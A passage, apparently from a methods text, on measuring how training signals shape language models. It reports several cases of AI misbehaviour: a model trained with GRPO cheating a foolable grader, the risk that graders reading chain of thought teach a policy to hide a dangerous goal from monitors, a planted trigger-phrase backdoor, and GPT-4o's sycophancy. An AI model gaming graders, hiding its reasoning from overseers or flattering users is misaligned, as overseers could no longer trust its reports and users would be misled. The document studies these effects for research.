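Adding tasks shrinks only the second term. With 10,000 tasks the standard error is 1.56 points, and with infinitely many it is still 1.41. Training each arm a second time and testing the new models on 6,000 fresh tasks reduces the standard error to 1.17. The training run is the unit of analysis when the question is how a channel affects models trained by this recipe, and an experiment with one run per arm can't estimate σ.

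In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. When accuracy didn't improve, they spent several weeks building five more training sets before checking how much results varied between runs. They then retrained one configuration, changing only the random seed. Three seeds scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. The size of the test, 1,000 questions, implied an error of only ±3.4 points.

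Some other behaviours of the same three models hardly varied. All three reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning ranged from 132 to 152 words across the models. But the share of answers without the requested final line varied much more, at 10%, 41% and 3%. A developer therefore has to measure σ separately for each behaviour.

### How much language models vary

Published estimates of run-to-run variation differ a great deal. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports standard deviations between training seeds of 0.03 to 0.56 points in the average score over several tests, for models with 1.34 and 3.33 billion weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy on most tests between 1.3-billion-weight models trained on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds, though HellaSwag was relatively stable. Averaging over several tests usually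 hides some of the variation in each one.

The seed usually controls both the starting weights and the order of the data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varies them separately for a model of 300 million weights, with five runs per setting. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and their variances added, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Five runs per setting are too few to rule that out, but the result fits earlier findings that a small disturbance is enough to produce most of the variation.

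Researchers can also vary less between runs than they intend. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed setting never reached the code that shuffles the data, so all three runs used the same data order. The spread in its results is therefore only a lower bound on run-to-run variation.

Some training runs fail. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) studied 50 pretraining runs at five model sizes and found mostly consistent training, with a few outliers. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes one such outlier, at 410 million weights, in which the influence of different kinds of data followed a pattern not seen in the other seeds. The 68.7% in the Greek experiment also looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation. If one run in three fails this way, an arm of two or three runs may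 contain no failures or several, and its average will be misleading in either case.

A developer with a single run can still learn which tests are noisy by comparing scores across its last checkpoints. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten 1-billion-weight models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Tests whose scores varied more across these models also tended to vary more between the last checkpoints of one run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy stayed within a 1.7-point range over the last 30 checkpoints. The variation between checkpoints can help a developer choose a stable test, but it can't be used as an estimate of σ, because a high correlation doesn't mean that the two kinds of variation are equally large.

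### The detection limit

The detection limit is the smallest effect that an experiment would reliably have found. For two arms of n runs each, with 80% power at the 5% level, it is approximately

$$2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The part after 2.8 is the standard error of the difference between the two averages. An observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For that to happen in 80% of experiments, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total.

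The formula treats σ as known. With only a few runs, the developer has to estimate it from those same runs, which raises the limit. For σ = 1 point:

| Runs per arm | Limit by the formula | Limit when σ is estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 points | 3.1 points |
| 5 | 1.8 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 20 | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |

To find a two-point influence of the corrections, the developer needs about five runs per arm.

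In the Greek experiment σ was 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that, for 90% power, they would need about 11 runs per arm to confirm their largest effect, of 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. Both were more than they could run. These run counts are also uncertain, because σ was estimated from only three runs and its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Across that interval, the number of runs per arm needed to confirm the 6.3-point effect ranges from 3 to about 400. The one accuracy effect they still defend, a 6.9-point difference linked to a second phase of training, is based on 15 separately trained models (p = 0.0008).

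Pairing runs can lower the limit. Each pair has one run from each arm, with the same starting weights and data order, and the developer analyses the differences within pairs. If the scores within pairs have correlation ρ, the 2/n in the formula becomes 2(1 − ρ)/n, so a correlation of 0.5 lowers the limit as much as doubling the number of runs. But runs that share a seed can still drift apart, as Singh's did on different graphics cards. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used pairs to test whether a first stage of training on artificial sequences helps 3-billion-weight models. Loss on a test of word-for-word recall fell by 0.033 on average over three seeds, but it rose by 0.014 in one of them, so a developer who ran only that seed would have reported the opposite effect.

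### When one run is enough

Randomising regions or tags within a single run gives a valid test without an estimate of σ, because the permutation and rank tests calculate probability from the random draw.

The conclusion applies to that one model, which is enough for an author who wants to show that a company trained on their text, or for a developer who wants to know whether corrections shaped the assistant now in use. It doesn't estimate the average effect over runs, which is how influence is defined, and the next model trained by the same recipe might respond more strongly or not at all. In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments with random rewards, four of eight runs accounted for most of the average gain, so a researcher with only one run would have had about an even chance of missing most of it.

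The result also applies only to the regions included in the draw. A result for twelve office skills does not extend to a thirteenth unless the developer picked the twelve at random from a larger list.

### Showing that an effect is absent

A non-significant difference is often reported as no difference. Kirouane and Petrocheilos do this, although they had just shown how noisy their scores were. They had predicted that a model trained on the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning would score more than 2 points higher than one trained on the same number chosen at random. The two models scored 69.5% and 69.0%, and they concluded that data selection does nothing. If each score comes from one run, and σ is 4.4 points here too, the 95% interval extends about 12 points on either side of that half-point difference, so selection could have helped or harmed a great deal.

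An equivalence test assumes that an effect is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. Before seeing any results, the developer must choose a margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter. The effect counts as absent only if its whole confidence interval lies within the margin. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is equivalent to using a 90% interval for this check.

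On the last rung of the coarsening ladder, the right-or-wrong arm scored 62% and the constant arm 61%. Suppose the developer decided in advance that a gain of less than 2 points would not justify collecting verdicts, and that σ is 1 point. With three runs per arm, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.7 to 2.7 points. Because the interval includes both zero and gains above 2 points, the experiment has not shown that verdicts help or that their benefit is too small to justify collecting them.

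With 20 runs per arm and the same averages, the interval would be 0.5 to 1.5 points. The improvement from verdicts would then be statistically significant but smaller than the developer cares about.

About five runs per arm give an 80% chance of passing this test if the true difference is zero, but the developer needs about 13 per arm if the true difference is 1 point. Almost any experiment would pass with a margin of 5 points, so the developer should also explain how they chose the margin.

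### Cases where the channel is known to work

A broken experiment can also produce a narrow interval around zero. If a program drops the verdicts before training, 20 runs will give a precise estimate of zero influence, even if the verdicts would have influenced the model. A positive control guards against this. It is a case in which the channel is known to work, and it goes through the same training and test. Among the canary classes, the known channel is the positive control.

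The ladder already contains a positive control. Written corrections beat the constant by 8 points, so feedback can pass through the editing model and the fine-tuning and affect the test results. But detecting an 8-point effect doesn't prove that the experiment could detect a 2-point effect. A better control would have an expected effect close to the margin, such as written corrections on only a quarter of the requests.

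*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) shows how a null result can come from the training algorithm. The tasks used hidden automata, simple machines that move between a few states as they receive symbols. In the parity task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. A small network chose about half the symbols, and the rest were random. The network's input included the symbols but never the state, and its reward was 1 if the machine ended in the right state. To test whether the network had learned to track the state, Allchin trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the state from the network's internal activity.

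With A2C, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, the network did no better than random play on parity, and the probe was at chance. One explanation was that a single reward at the end can't teach the state. The other was that A2C was too weak. Allchin had already established that the same network tracked the state perfectly when trained on it directly, which ruled out a network that was too small. Before running the deciding experiment, Allchin wrote down both explanations, the four arms and the rule for choosing between the explanations. Each arm had five seeds. The last two columns show how many points the probe gained over always guessing the most common state:

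| Algorithm | Credit for the final reward | Parity | Remainder after division by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Equal for all steps | 1 | 2 |
| A2C | Less for earlier steps | 2 | 15 |
| PPO | Equal for all steps | 13 | 34 |
| PPO | Less for earlier steps | 20 | 21 |

Switching to PPO made the larger difference in most comparisons, so under the rule, the optimiser was the cause. The probe still fell well short of its maximum, about 46 points on parity and 60 on the other task.

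Allchin also trained A2C for five times as long, with ten seeds. On the division task, the probe's gain rose from 2 to 34 points, so the original null result there came from too little training. On the parity task, the gain stayed at 2 points.

The control does not entirely rule out the reward as a cause of the null result, though, because it varied how the algorithm divided credit among the steps but kept the reward the same. When Allchin supplied a reward at every step, based on the chance of success under the best possible play, the probe gained 30 points on parity, more than with PPO alone. Either a stronger optimiser or a more informative reward can therefore turn the same null result into a gain. If the right-or-wrong and constant arms tie, the developer should try a longer run or a better optimiser before attributing the tie to the verdicts.

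Nyaupane and Bhupatiraju (2026), in *When Does Feedback Help?*, had a different reason for doubt, because feedback might not have been useful in their task at all. They simulated voltage-clamp experiments, in which a scientist holds a cell's membrane at chosen voltages and records the current. Each of five small trained networks chose two voltage pulses in turn, each short or long, and received the recorded current after the first. Their choices led to better predictions than those of planning programs that wrongly assumed perfect equipment. But the networks chose two long pulses in all 1,200 tests, and hiding the current changed none of their choices, so they had learned a good fixed routine and were ignoring the feedback.

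The researchers then built a case where feedback should help. After a fixed first pulse, the network chose one of four other pulses, and the best choice depended on which of two cell types the first current revealed. Three pilot versions had failed, either because the cells were too easy to identify or because knowing the type didn't help. In the final version, all four trained networks picked one pulse for all 100 simulated cells of the first type and another for all 100 of the second. With the current hidden, they always picked the same pulse. Feedback reduced the remaining uncertainty about the cell from 0.284 to 0.199 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

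This shows that hiding the current can reveal the use of feedback. It is still unclear why the first networks ignored it, because the second task also used larger networks and 1,600 training episodes instead of 40 after a short warm-up. A positive control that changes only how useful the feedback is would separate these explanations.

Even in the second task, feedback improved predictions of how the cell would respond to a new voltage pattern by only 0.0000047 nats per measurement, although the interval for this gain excluded zero.

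### Ten experiments in one run

Repeated runs and positive controls are expensive, but testing many channels at once spreads the cost. *Train Once, Answer All* describes ten experiments inside a single pretraining run, which retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens and took 15 days on eight GPUs. Together the experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data.

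The comparison model was an existing OLMo 2 run with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, apart from the changes made for the experiments. Since the original run was much longer, the researchers took its checkpoint at step 90,000 and finished training it with the same falling learning rate as their own model. The models with and without the experiments ended with almost the same loss on fresh text, 2.6100 and 2.6088, and correctly answered 55.15% and 55.51% of 10,000 held-out test questions, respectively.

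Five of the experiments repeated earlier work:

- Planting test questions raised accuracy on them by about 1 point after 4 repetitions and 19 points after 144, and later training removed much of the effect.
- Canaries with rare tokens were easier to detect than canaries with random ones.
- A trigger phrase in 0.1% of the data taught the model to repeat its prompt.
- The model completed 74.4% of a set of passages word for word although the researchers had removed every exact copy.
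- The loss on a single batch of text dropped sharply after the model trained on it, then mostly recovered.

All five agreed with the original findings in direction, which is what the researchers set out to check, but the effect sizes sometimes differed. In the original study of deleted passages, for instance, the model completed about 40% of them.

Three further experiments were new. In one, synthetic arithmetic problems made up 0.09% of the data, and the model solved 51.5% of new five-step problems, against 5.8% for the comparison model. In another, a program checked every 1,000 steps how well the model knew some invented facts and adjusted how often they appeared. The third showed that the model retains traces of random noise added to its input. The paper reports no results for the remaining two.

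### Testing for interactions

Experiments can safely share a training run only if none of them changes another's outcome. To check this with little compute, the researchers trained a checkpoint of the original model for 100 steps with about 1% of the data replaced by one experiment's data, then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this with each of the other experiments' data and with all the experiments' data together. They also let the checkpoint train normally for 2,000 steps and measured every outcome 20 times. They treated a change as significant only if it exceeded the range of those measurements.

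As a positive control, the study used common language-model tests, which overlap in content, so training on one should affect results on others. The method detected this effect when training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. The study found no significant interaction among the experiments themselves, and the result was similar at a later checkpoint and with models of 7 and 13 billion weights.

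The method can't test the effect of the deleted passages, because that experiment requires a model that never trained on them, and the checkpoint already had. It can also miss interactions that build up over 100,000 steps or arise only early in training.

A less obvious gap is that the method never trains a model on just two experiments together. It measures whether the arithmetic data alone changes how well a model knows invented facts it has not trained on. But the arithmetic data might instead change how quickly a model learns those facts when they are also in the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues reported such an interaction, finding that codes left a stronger trace when the data contained other canaries. Only the run with all the experiments could reveal this kind of effect, and in that run two opposite interactions could cancel each other out.

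A finding of "no significant interaction" is also a null result. The researchers set no margin in advance, and they estimated normal fluctuation from successive checkpoints of one run, which resemble one another more than separate runs would. They would miss an interaction smaller than that range of fluctuation, although it could still matter to a developer looking for an influence of 1 or 2 points.

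A developer who can afford several full training runs can test channels jointly and check for interactions. Suppose there are ten channels and 20 runs, with σ again 1 point. If each channel gets its own pair of runs, one with it and one without, the detection limit is about 4 points even if σ is known. If each run instead includes about half the channels, in combinations balanced so that each channel is present in ten runs and absent from ten, the limit for each channel falls to about 1.4 points. The developer can then roughly check whether two channels interact by comparing one channel's effect in the runs with and without the other.

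## Tracing a channel in deployed systems

Most of these experiments need to be planned before training starts, and often they aren't. A company may notice an odd habit in a model that millions of people already use, or find out that a grader has read text it should not have seen, and have no second model for comparison. Investigators then have to work with logs, saved checkpoints and whatever part of the training they can afford to repeat.

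### The goblin investigation

In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to the training for "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. Users who selected it got a system prompt that asked for a playful, nerdy mentor, and in reinforcement learning a separate reward encouraged the style. The findings bear on different links between a signal and a model's behaviour:

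| Finding | Link | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions | Behaviour in use | The Nerdy prompt, or the people who chose it |
| The Nerdy reward favoured outputs with creature words in 76.2% of audited datasets | From data to training signal | Those outputs were more playful in other ways too |
| During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt | From signal to weights and behaviour | Something else in training raised both |
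| The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, a later model, contained many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" | Collection and filtering | The examples were there but had little effect |

By these shares, Nerdy answers mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers did. But a prompt that asks for playful language could produce that difference even if the reward had no effect. OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers dropped. Retiring it would by itself cut total mentions by about 66% if former Nerdy users then saw goblins as often as everyone else, so the drop is also weak evidence about training.

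OpenAI examined the reward by using Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". Comparing within a task rules out the possibility that goblins and high scores occur together only because some tasks tend to produce both. It doesn't isolate the effect of the word, because an output that mentions a goblin probably contains other jokes. A more direct test, which requires no training, would be to replace "goblin" with "bug" in a finished output and score both versions.

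OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from Nerdy training to ordinary answers, but it reports no retrained control to test this causal claim. Another reward, or a batch of fine-tuning data full of goblins, could also have raised goblin mentions under every prompt, and the two rates might then have risen in proportion as they did. To test the claim, OpenAI would have to retrain from an earlier checkpoint with a Nerdy reward that ignores creature words, keep everything else the same, and count goblin mentions in ordinary answers.

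GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. The Nerdy prompt can't have caused those mentions, so the tendency was probably in the weights. OpenAI suspects a loop in which the reward made creature words more common, the model's outputs went into later fine-tuning data, and training on those outputs made the words even more common.

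Such a loop would make the missing control harder to run. An arm that drops the Nerdy reward but keeps outputs from older models would still receive part of the reward's influence through those outputs, so the comparison would understate the reward's effect. To avoid this, the developer would also have to replace those outputs with text from a model that never trained on the reward. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Because it did both, if a later model doesn't mention goblins, that won't show which step mattered.

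### How easily a habit spreads

A controlled experiment on small models suggests that transfer of this kind is possible but not automatic. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned open models on answers that mention goblins, with a persona prompt in front of every example. One of their prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. They then counted mentions under the training prompt and under other prompts. In one arm, the model had already trained on goblin answers under the default prompt, which contains no added instructions:

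| Goblin training | Mentions under the persona prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Default prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Persona training alone had almost no effect outside the persona. After training under the default prompt, it raised the figure outside the persona by about 22 points, from 46.4% to 68.0%, so the 68.0% alone would overstate how much its effect spread.

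How far a habit spreads also depends on the training prompt. After training with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. Habits tended to spread further when the training prompt left the model's internal activity closer to its default state. For Qwen3-4B, the correlation between distance from the default state and how narrowly a habit stayed with its prompt was 0.72.

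These goblin models were trained on finished answers, whereas OpenAI's were trained with rewards. Zhao and colleagues also used GRPO to train a model on programming tasks with a grader it could fool. The prompt during training always described an expert programmer. The model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 41.8% to 54.7% under three others, including one that told it not to cheat. So a habit rewarded under one prompt can appear under others too. This makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, particularly if its models already had a slight tendency to mention goblins, but the experiments can't show how much of the rise in OpenAI's models came from the Nerdy reward.

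### Searching because somebody noticed

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

Those figures look less remarkable given that somebody picked the words because they seemed to be surging. English has thousands of rare words, and some will surge between any two releases because of a popular game, a news story or an unrelated change in training. A surge in a word picked this way isn't evidence of what caused it.

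The reward audit has a similar weakness. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring creature words in 16. If the datasets were independent, a reward with no preference would favour creature words in at least 16 of 21 with a probability of about 0.013. But the Nerdy reward "stood out" from an unstated number of others. If there were ten rewards with no preference, the chance that at least one would reach this result is about one in eight. This calculation is probably too harsh, because there was already good reason to suspect the Nerdy reward, given how common the mentions were in Nerdy answers.

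A better procedure is to form the hypothesis on some of the evidence and test it on the rest. Once the investigators suspected the Nerdy reward, they could have predicted in writing that it would also favour "ogre" and "troll" but not equally rare words for furniture. OpenAI did later identify raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate, but it found this by continuing the search rather than by testing a prediction.

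### Reasoning text that graders should not have read

In another investigation, OpenAI started from the channel instead of the behaviour. An automatic system scanned past training runs and found that some of the language models that graded the policy's work had read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Developers rely on this reasoning to monitor models, but a policy that loses reward for suspicious reasoning may learn to omit it while behaving as before.

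Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from 2026, examines the evidence behind OpenAI's conclusion that accidentally grading the reasoning was unlikely to have caused substantial harm. OpenAI compared scores from graders that could see the reasoning with scores from graders that could not. The two agreed about as often as two graders that could not see the reasoning and had slightly different wording in their instructions. OpenAI also found that a monitorability score, which measures how useful the reasoning is for monitoring a model, stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training.

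OpenAI repeated the training of only one of the models, GPT-5.4 Instant, for comparison and found the monitorability score unaffected. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete attempts at a task). For that model, the evidence is the grader comparison and a stable score during a single run.

Redwood Research objects that an effect too small to detect in the grader comparison could still matter over a very long training run. It thinks two graders without access to the reasoning could disagree 3% of the time, which would hide an extra percentage point of disagreement caused by the reasoning. With independent samples and the usual 80% power, distinguishing 3% from 4% takes about 5,300 transcripts per comparison, and distinguishing 3% from 3.1% takes about 460,000.

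The reviewer gives an example of what the comparison could miss. Suppose the policy mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the score only in those cases. Those cases would make up 15 of every million trajectories in the run. (The reviewer gives ten times that figure, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The policy might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore the monitorability score, stayed the same.

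The effect of such rare penalties depends on the size of the run, which OpenAI keeps secret. The reviewer guesses it could have been ten trillion tokens. At that size, if reading the reasoning changed 1% of the affected grader's scores, about 1.5 billion tokens would have carried the wrong incentive. That might be more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment has used to study how quickly rewards make reasoning less revealing.

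To test the effect of such pressure, OpenAI deliberately graded the chain of thought in several experiments. In all but one, the grading applied to more samples than in any released model, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. This amount of training was not enough to change the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured. The reviewer finds this evidence compelling for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But training might remove rare admissions of a bad goal much faster than it changes general style, and the experiments did not test for that.

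The reviewer concludes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern from the accident, and estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the models learned to suppress something worrying. This assessment depends partly on trusting OpenAI, which shared the draft early and added missing information on request. The reviewer would not find the evidence convincing if OpenAI had selected it to persuade.

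Outputs from earlier models also make the graders' effect hard to isolate. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on text from old ones, so a model could inherit uninformative reasoning even if no grader ever read its own. Rewards on final answers can also spill over and change the reasoning. The reviewer considers it very plausible that both matter more than the accident. If a developer fixed the graders and the next model's reasoning was no more informative, the developer could not conclude that the graders had been harmless, because the new model might have learned uninformative reasoning from its predecessor.

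### User ratings as one suspect among several

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

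OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days later, is more cautious. The update combined several changes, including changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

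Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the main reward favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 0.20, user ratings favour the flattering answer by 0.15, and some other change favours it by 0.10. The candid answer still earns more with either addition alone, but the flattering answer earns 0.05 more with both. Neither addition is the sole cause of the resulting sycophancy, since removing either would have prevented it.

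Reversing the update tests all its changes together, so it can't show what the ratings contributed. To find that out, OpenAI would need to retrain the model with the full update minus the ratings reward, and preferably also with the old recipe plus only that reward. Three changes that can each be present or absent make eight possible models. Testing the old model, each change alone and all three together covers five of them and omits the three models with exactly two changes. OpenAI reports no retrained comparison of this kind.

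Before launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and looked at thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. The results were positive, though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. No launch test measured sycophancy. If ratings teach a model to flatter people who like being flattered, the flattery will also raise its scores on a test based on ratings, so it will look like an improvement.

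Stored notes about users, which act through the prompt, were another suspected cause. OpenAI had seen them make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

The users had changed too. OpenAI writes that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more often than they had a year earlier. Suppose a model flatters people in 5% of work conversations and 20% of personal ones. If personal conversations grow from 10% to 30% of the total, the overall rate rises from 6.5% to 9.5% even though the model hasn't changed. An investigator can avoid mistaking a change in users for a change in the model by giving both versions the same requests instead of comparing logs from two periods. A change in users is unlikely to explain a shift that appeared within days of an update, but it could matter a great deal over several model generations, as with the goblins.

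### Adding noise to live predictions

An investigator who can't retrain a model may still be able to randomise part of the running system. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2014), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, developed a way to do this for models whose predictions can be self-fulfilling. Their example is a search engine that learns that people often click on news and therefore features results it classifies as "newsy". Featured results get more clicks, so the search engine rates them as newsier the next day.

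Today's and tomorrow's predictions are nearly always strongly correlated, feedback or no feedback, because newsy pages tend to stay newsy. The researchers therefore add a small random number ν to each prediction before the system uses it. They record ν and check whether tomorrow's prediction follows it:

$$\hat{y}^{(t+1)} = a + \beta\nu + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat\beta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat{y}^{(t+1)}, \nu)}{\operatorname{Var}(\nu)}$$

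ŷ is the model's prediction, t the day, a the average prediction and ε everything else that varies. If β is 0.2, raising today's published prediction by 10 points raises tomorrow's by 2. Because ν comes from a random number generator, it can be related to tomorrow's prediction only through the system's effect on the world, or by chance. The investigator doesn't need to know the route.

The standard error of the estimate is roughly

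$$\frac{\text{SD}(\hat{y}^{(t+1)})}{\text{SD}(\nu)\sqrt{n}}$$

where SD is the standard deviation and n the number of predictions. Suppose the office assistant gives each of 2,000 suppliers a risk score from 0 to 100. Staff check the invoices of high-scoring suppliers more carefully, find more errors, and write more corrections, on which the next model trains. The developer adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points to the displayed scores. If the next model's scores have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is 0.22, and a β of 0.2 would be invisible.

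Most of that variation is unrelated to the noise, since a supplier with a high score this year will probably have one next year. Wager and colleagues therefore predict the next score from the current one before noise is added, subtract that prediction, and use only the remainder in the regression. If the remainder has a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error falls to 0.07 and a β of 0.2 is about three standard errors from zero. Their full method also fits curves and jumps, for systems that react only when a prediction crosses a threshold.

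A pilot tested the method on about 100,000 log records from a classifier in a search engine, using half of them to simulate feedback. The researchers added the artificial feedback over five periods, with rules that deliberately violated the method's assumptions, and still recovered roughly the right curve. The pilot shows that the method can find feedback of a realistic size, but it tested only simulated feedback.

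Their model's weights also stayed fixed, so the feedback reached later predictions through the inputs, such as click rates. In the office assistant, feedback could reach later predictions through both the invoices and the training. The developer can separate these routes by scoring the new invoices with both the old model and the retrained one. If the old model's scores follow the noise, the noise acts through the inputs. Any additional response in the retrained model comes from training. The regression still misses spillover that raises every supplier's score equally, because it compares suppliers with one another.

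The noise can reveal feedback only from the day the developer adds it, so for earlier periods the developer has only the logs. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of research on predictions that affect their own outcomes, stresses that companies should record their predictions, and treats finding causes in those records as an important obstacle. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) shows that recorded predictions are not always enough to find the cause. If a model always gives the same score to the same invoice, nobody can tell whether the staff reacted to the score or to the invoice.

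Coarse predictions sometimes make it possible to trace the channel. If the assistant marks every supplier with a score above 50 in red, suppliers at 49.9 and 50.1 are almost identical but look different to the staff. A jump in later corrections at 50 then suggests that the colour affected them, as long as nothing else changes at that score.

### The order of the training data

Training already randomises the order of the data, and developers often record that order. At any point in training, the shuffle determines which texts the model has trained on so far. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci et al., 2024) uses this to estimate how much a model memorises without training a second one.

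They measure the log-probability that saved checkpoints assign to a group of texts, just before the model trains on the group and at later points. They do the same for held-out texts. The estimate of memorisation is the change for the trained texts minus the change for the held-out texts, a difference-in-differences as in the design with held-out skill regions. If the log-probability rises by 12 for the trained texts and by 9 for the held-out texts, the estimate of memorisation is 3, and the other 9 reflects the model's general improvement.

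Here too, the estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the training, the model would have improved equally on both groups of texts. It also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens, which is hard to violate. Parallel trends are easier to violate. They fail if the developer put the best texts last. They also fail if a second copy of a text appears later in the data, because the model would improve on that text again and the estimate would attribute the improvement to the first copy.

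Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of public models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using the versions trained on data without duplicates. They scored 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out texts at 96 checkpoints from the first pass through the data. Every group of texts left a trace right after the model trained on it. By the end of the pass, many of these traces were no longer statistically significant, and the strongest came from the last groups. They scored only about 100 texts for every 1,000 training steps, so some of the missing traces may have been too weak to detect.

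Larger models memorised more and kept it longer, while the smallest retained nothing measurable. The remaining trace levelled off after about 25,000 steps. An earlier study of the same models had found that a text's position made no difference, and Lesci and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the studies used different measures and statistics.

The office assistant's developer could apply this to a finished model if the training program had shuffled the corrections in with other data and saved checkpoints during training. The result would be this model's average memorisation of corrections it saw at about the same time. It would not measure whether the corrections improved the spreadsheet formulas, and the subtraction would remove any benefit that spilled over to the held-out corrections.

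The order of the training data can also help trace a channel from one model to the next. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the observation that models memorize recent training texts better than earlier ones. The test measures the log-probability that a model of unknown origin assigns to another model's training texts, then correlates these values with the order in which the other model was trained on them. If that order was random, an unrelated model will show no correlation except by chance, whatever the texts contain.

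The test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six of over 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. A second version needs only a few hundred tokens of the unknown model's writing, but the owner of the original model has to repeat the last part of its training several times on reshuffled data. A developer could use this second version to check whether examples in a fine-tuning set came from a particular older model.

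Fine-tuning left traces of the original training intact, including traces of the order of the texts. If the new office assistant started from the old one's weights, it may still behave according to corrections that are nowhere in its own training data, so a developer who finds none there has to search the old model's data as well.
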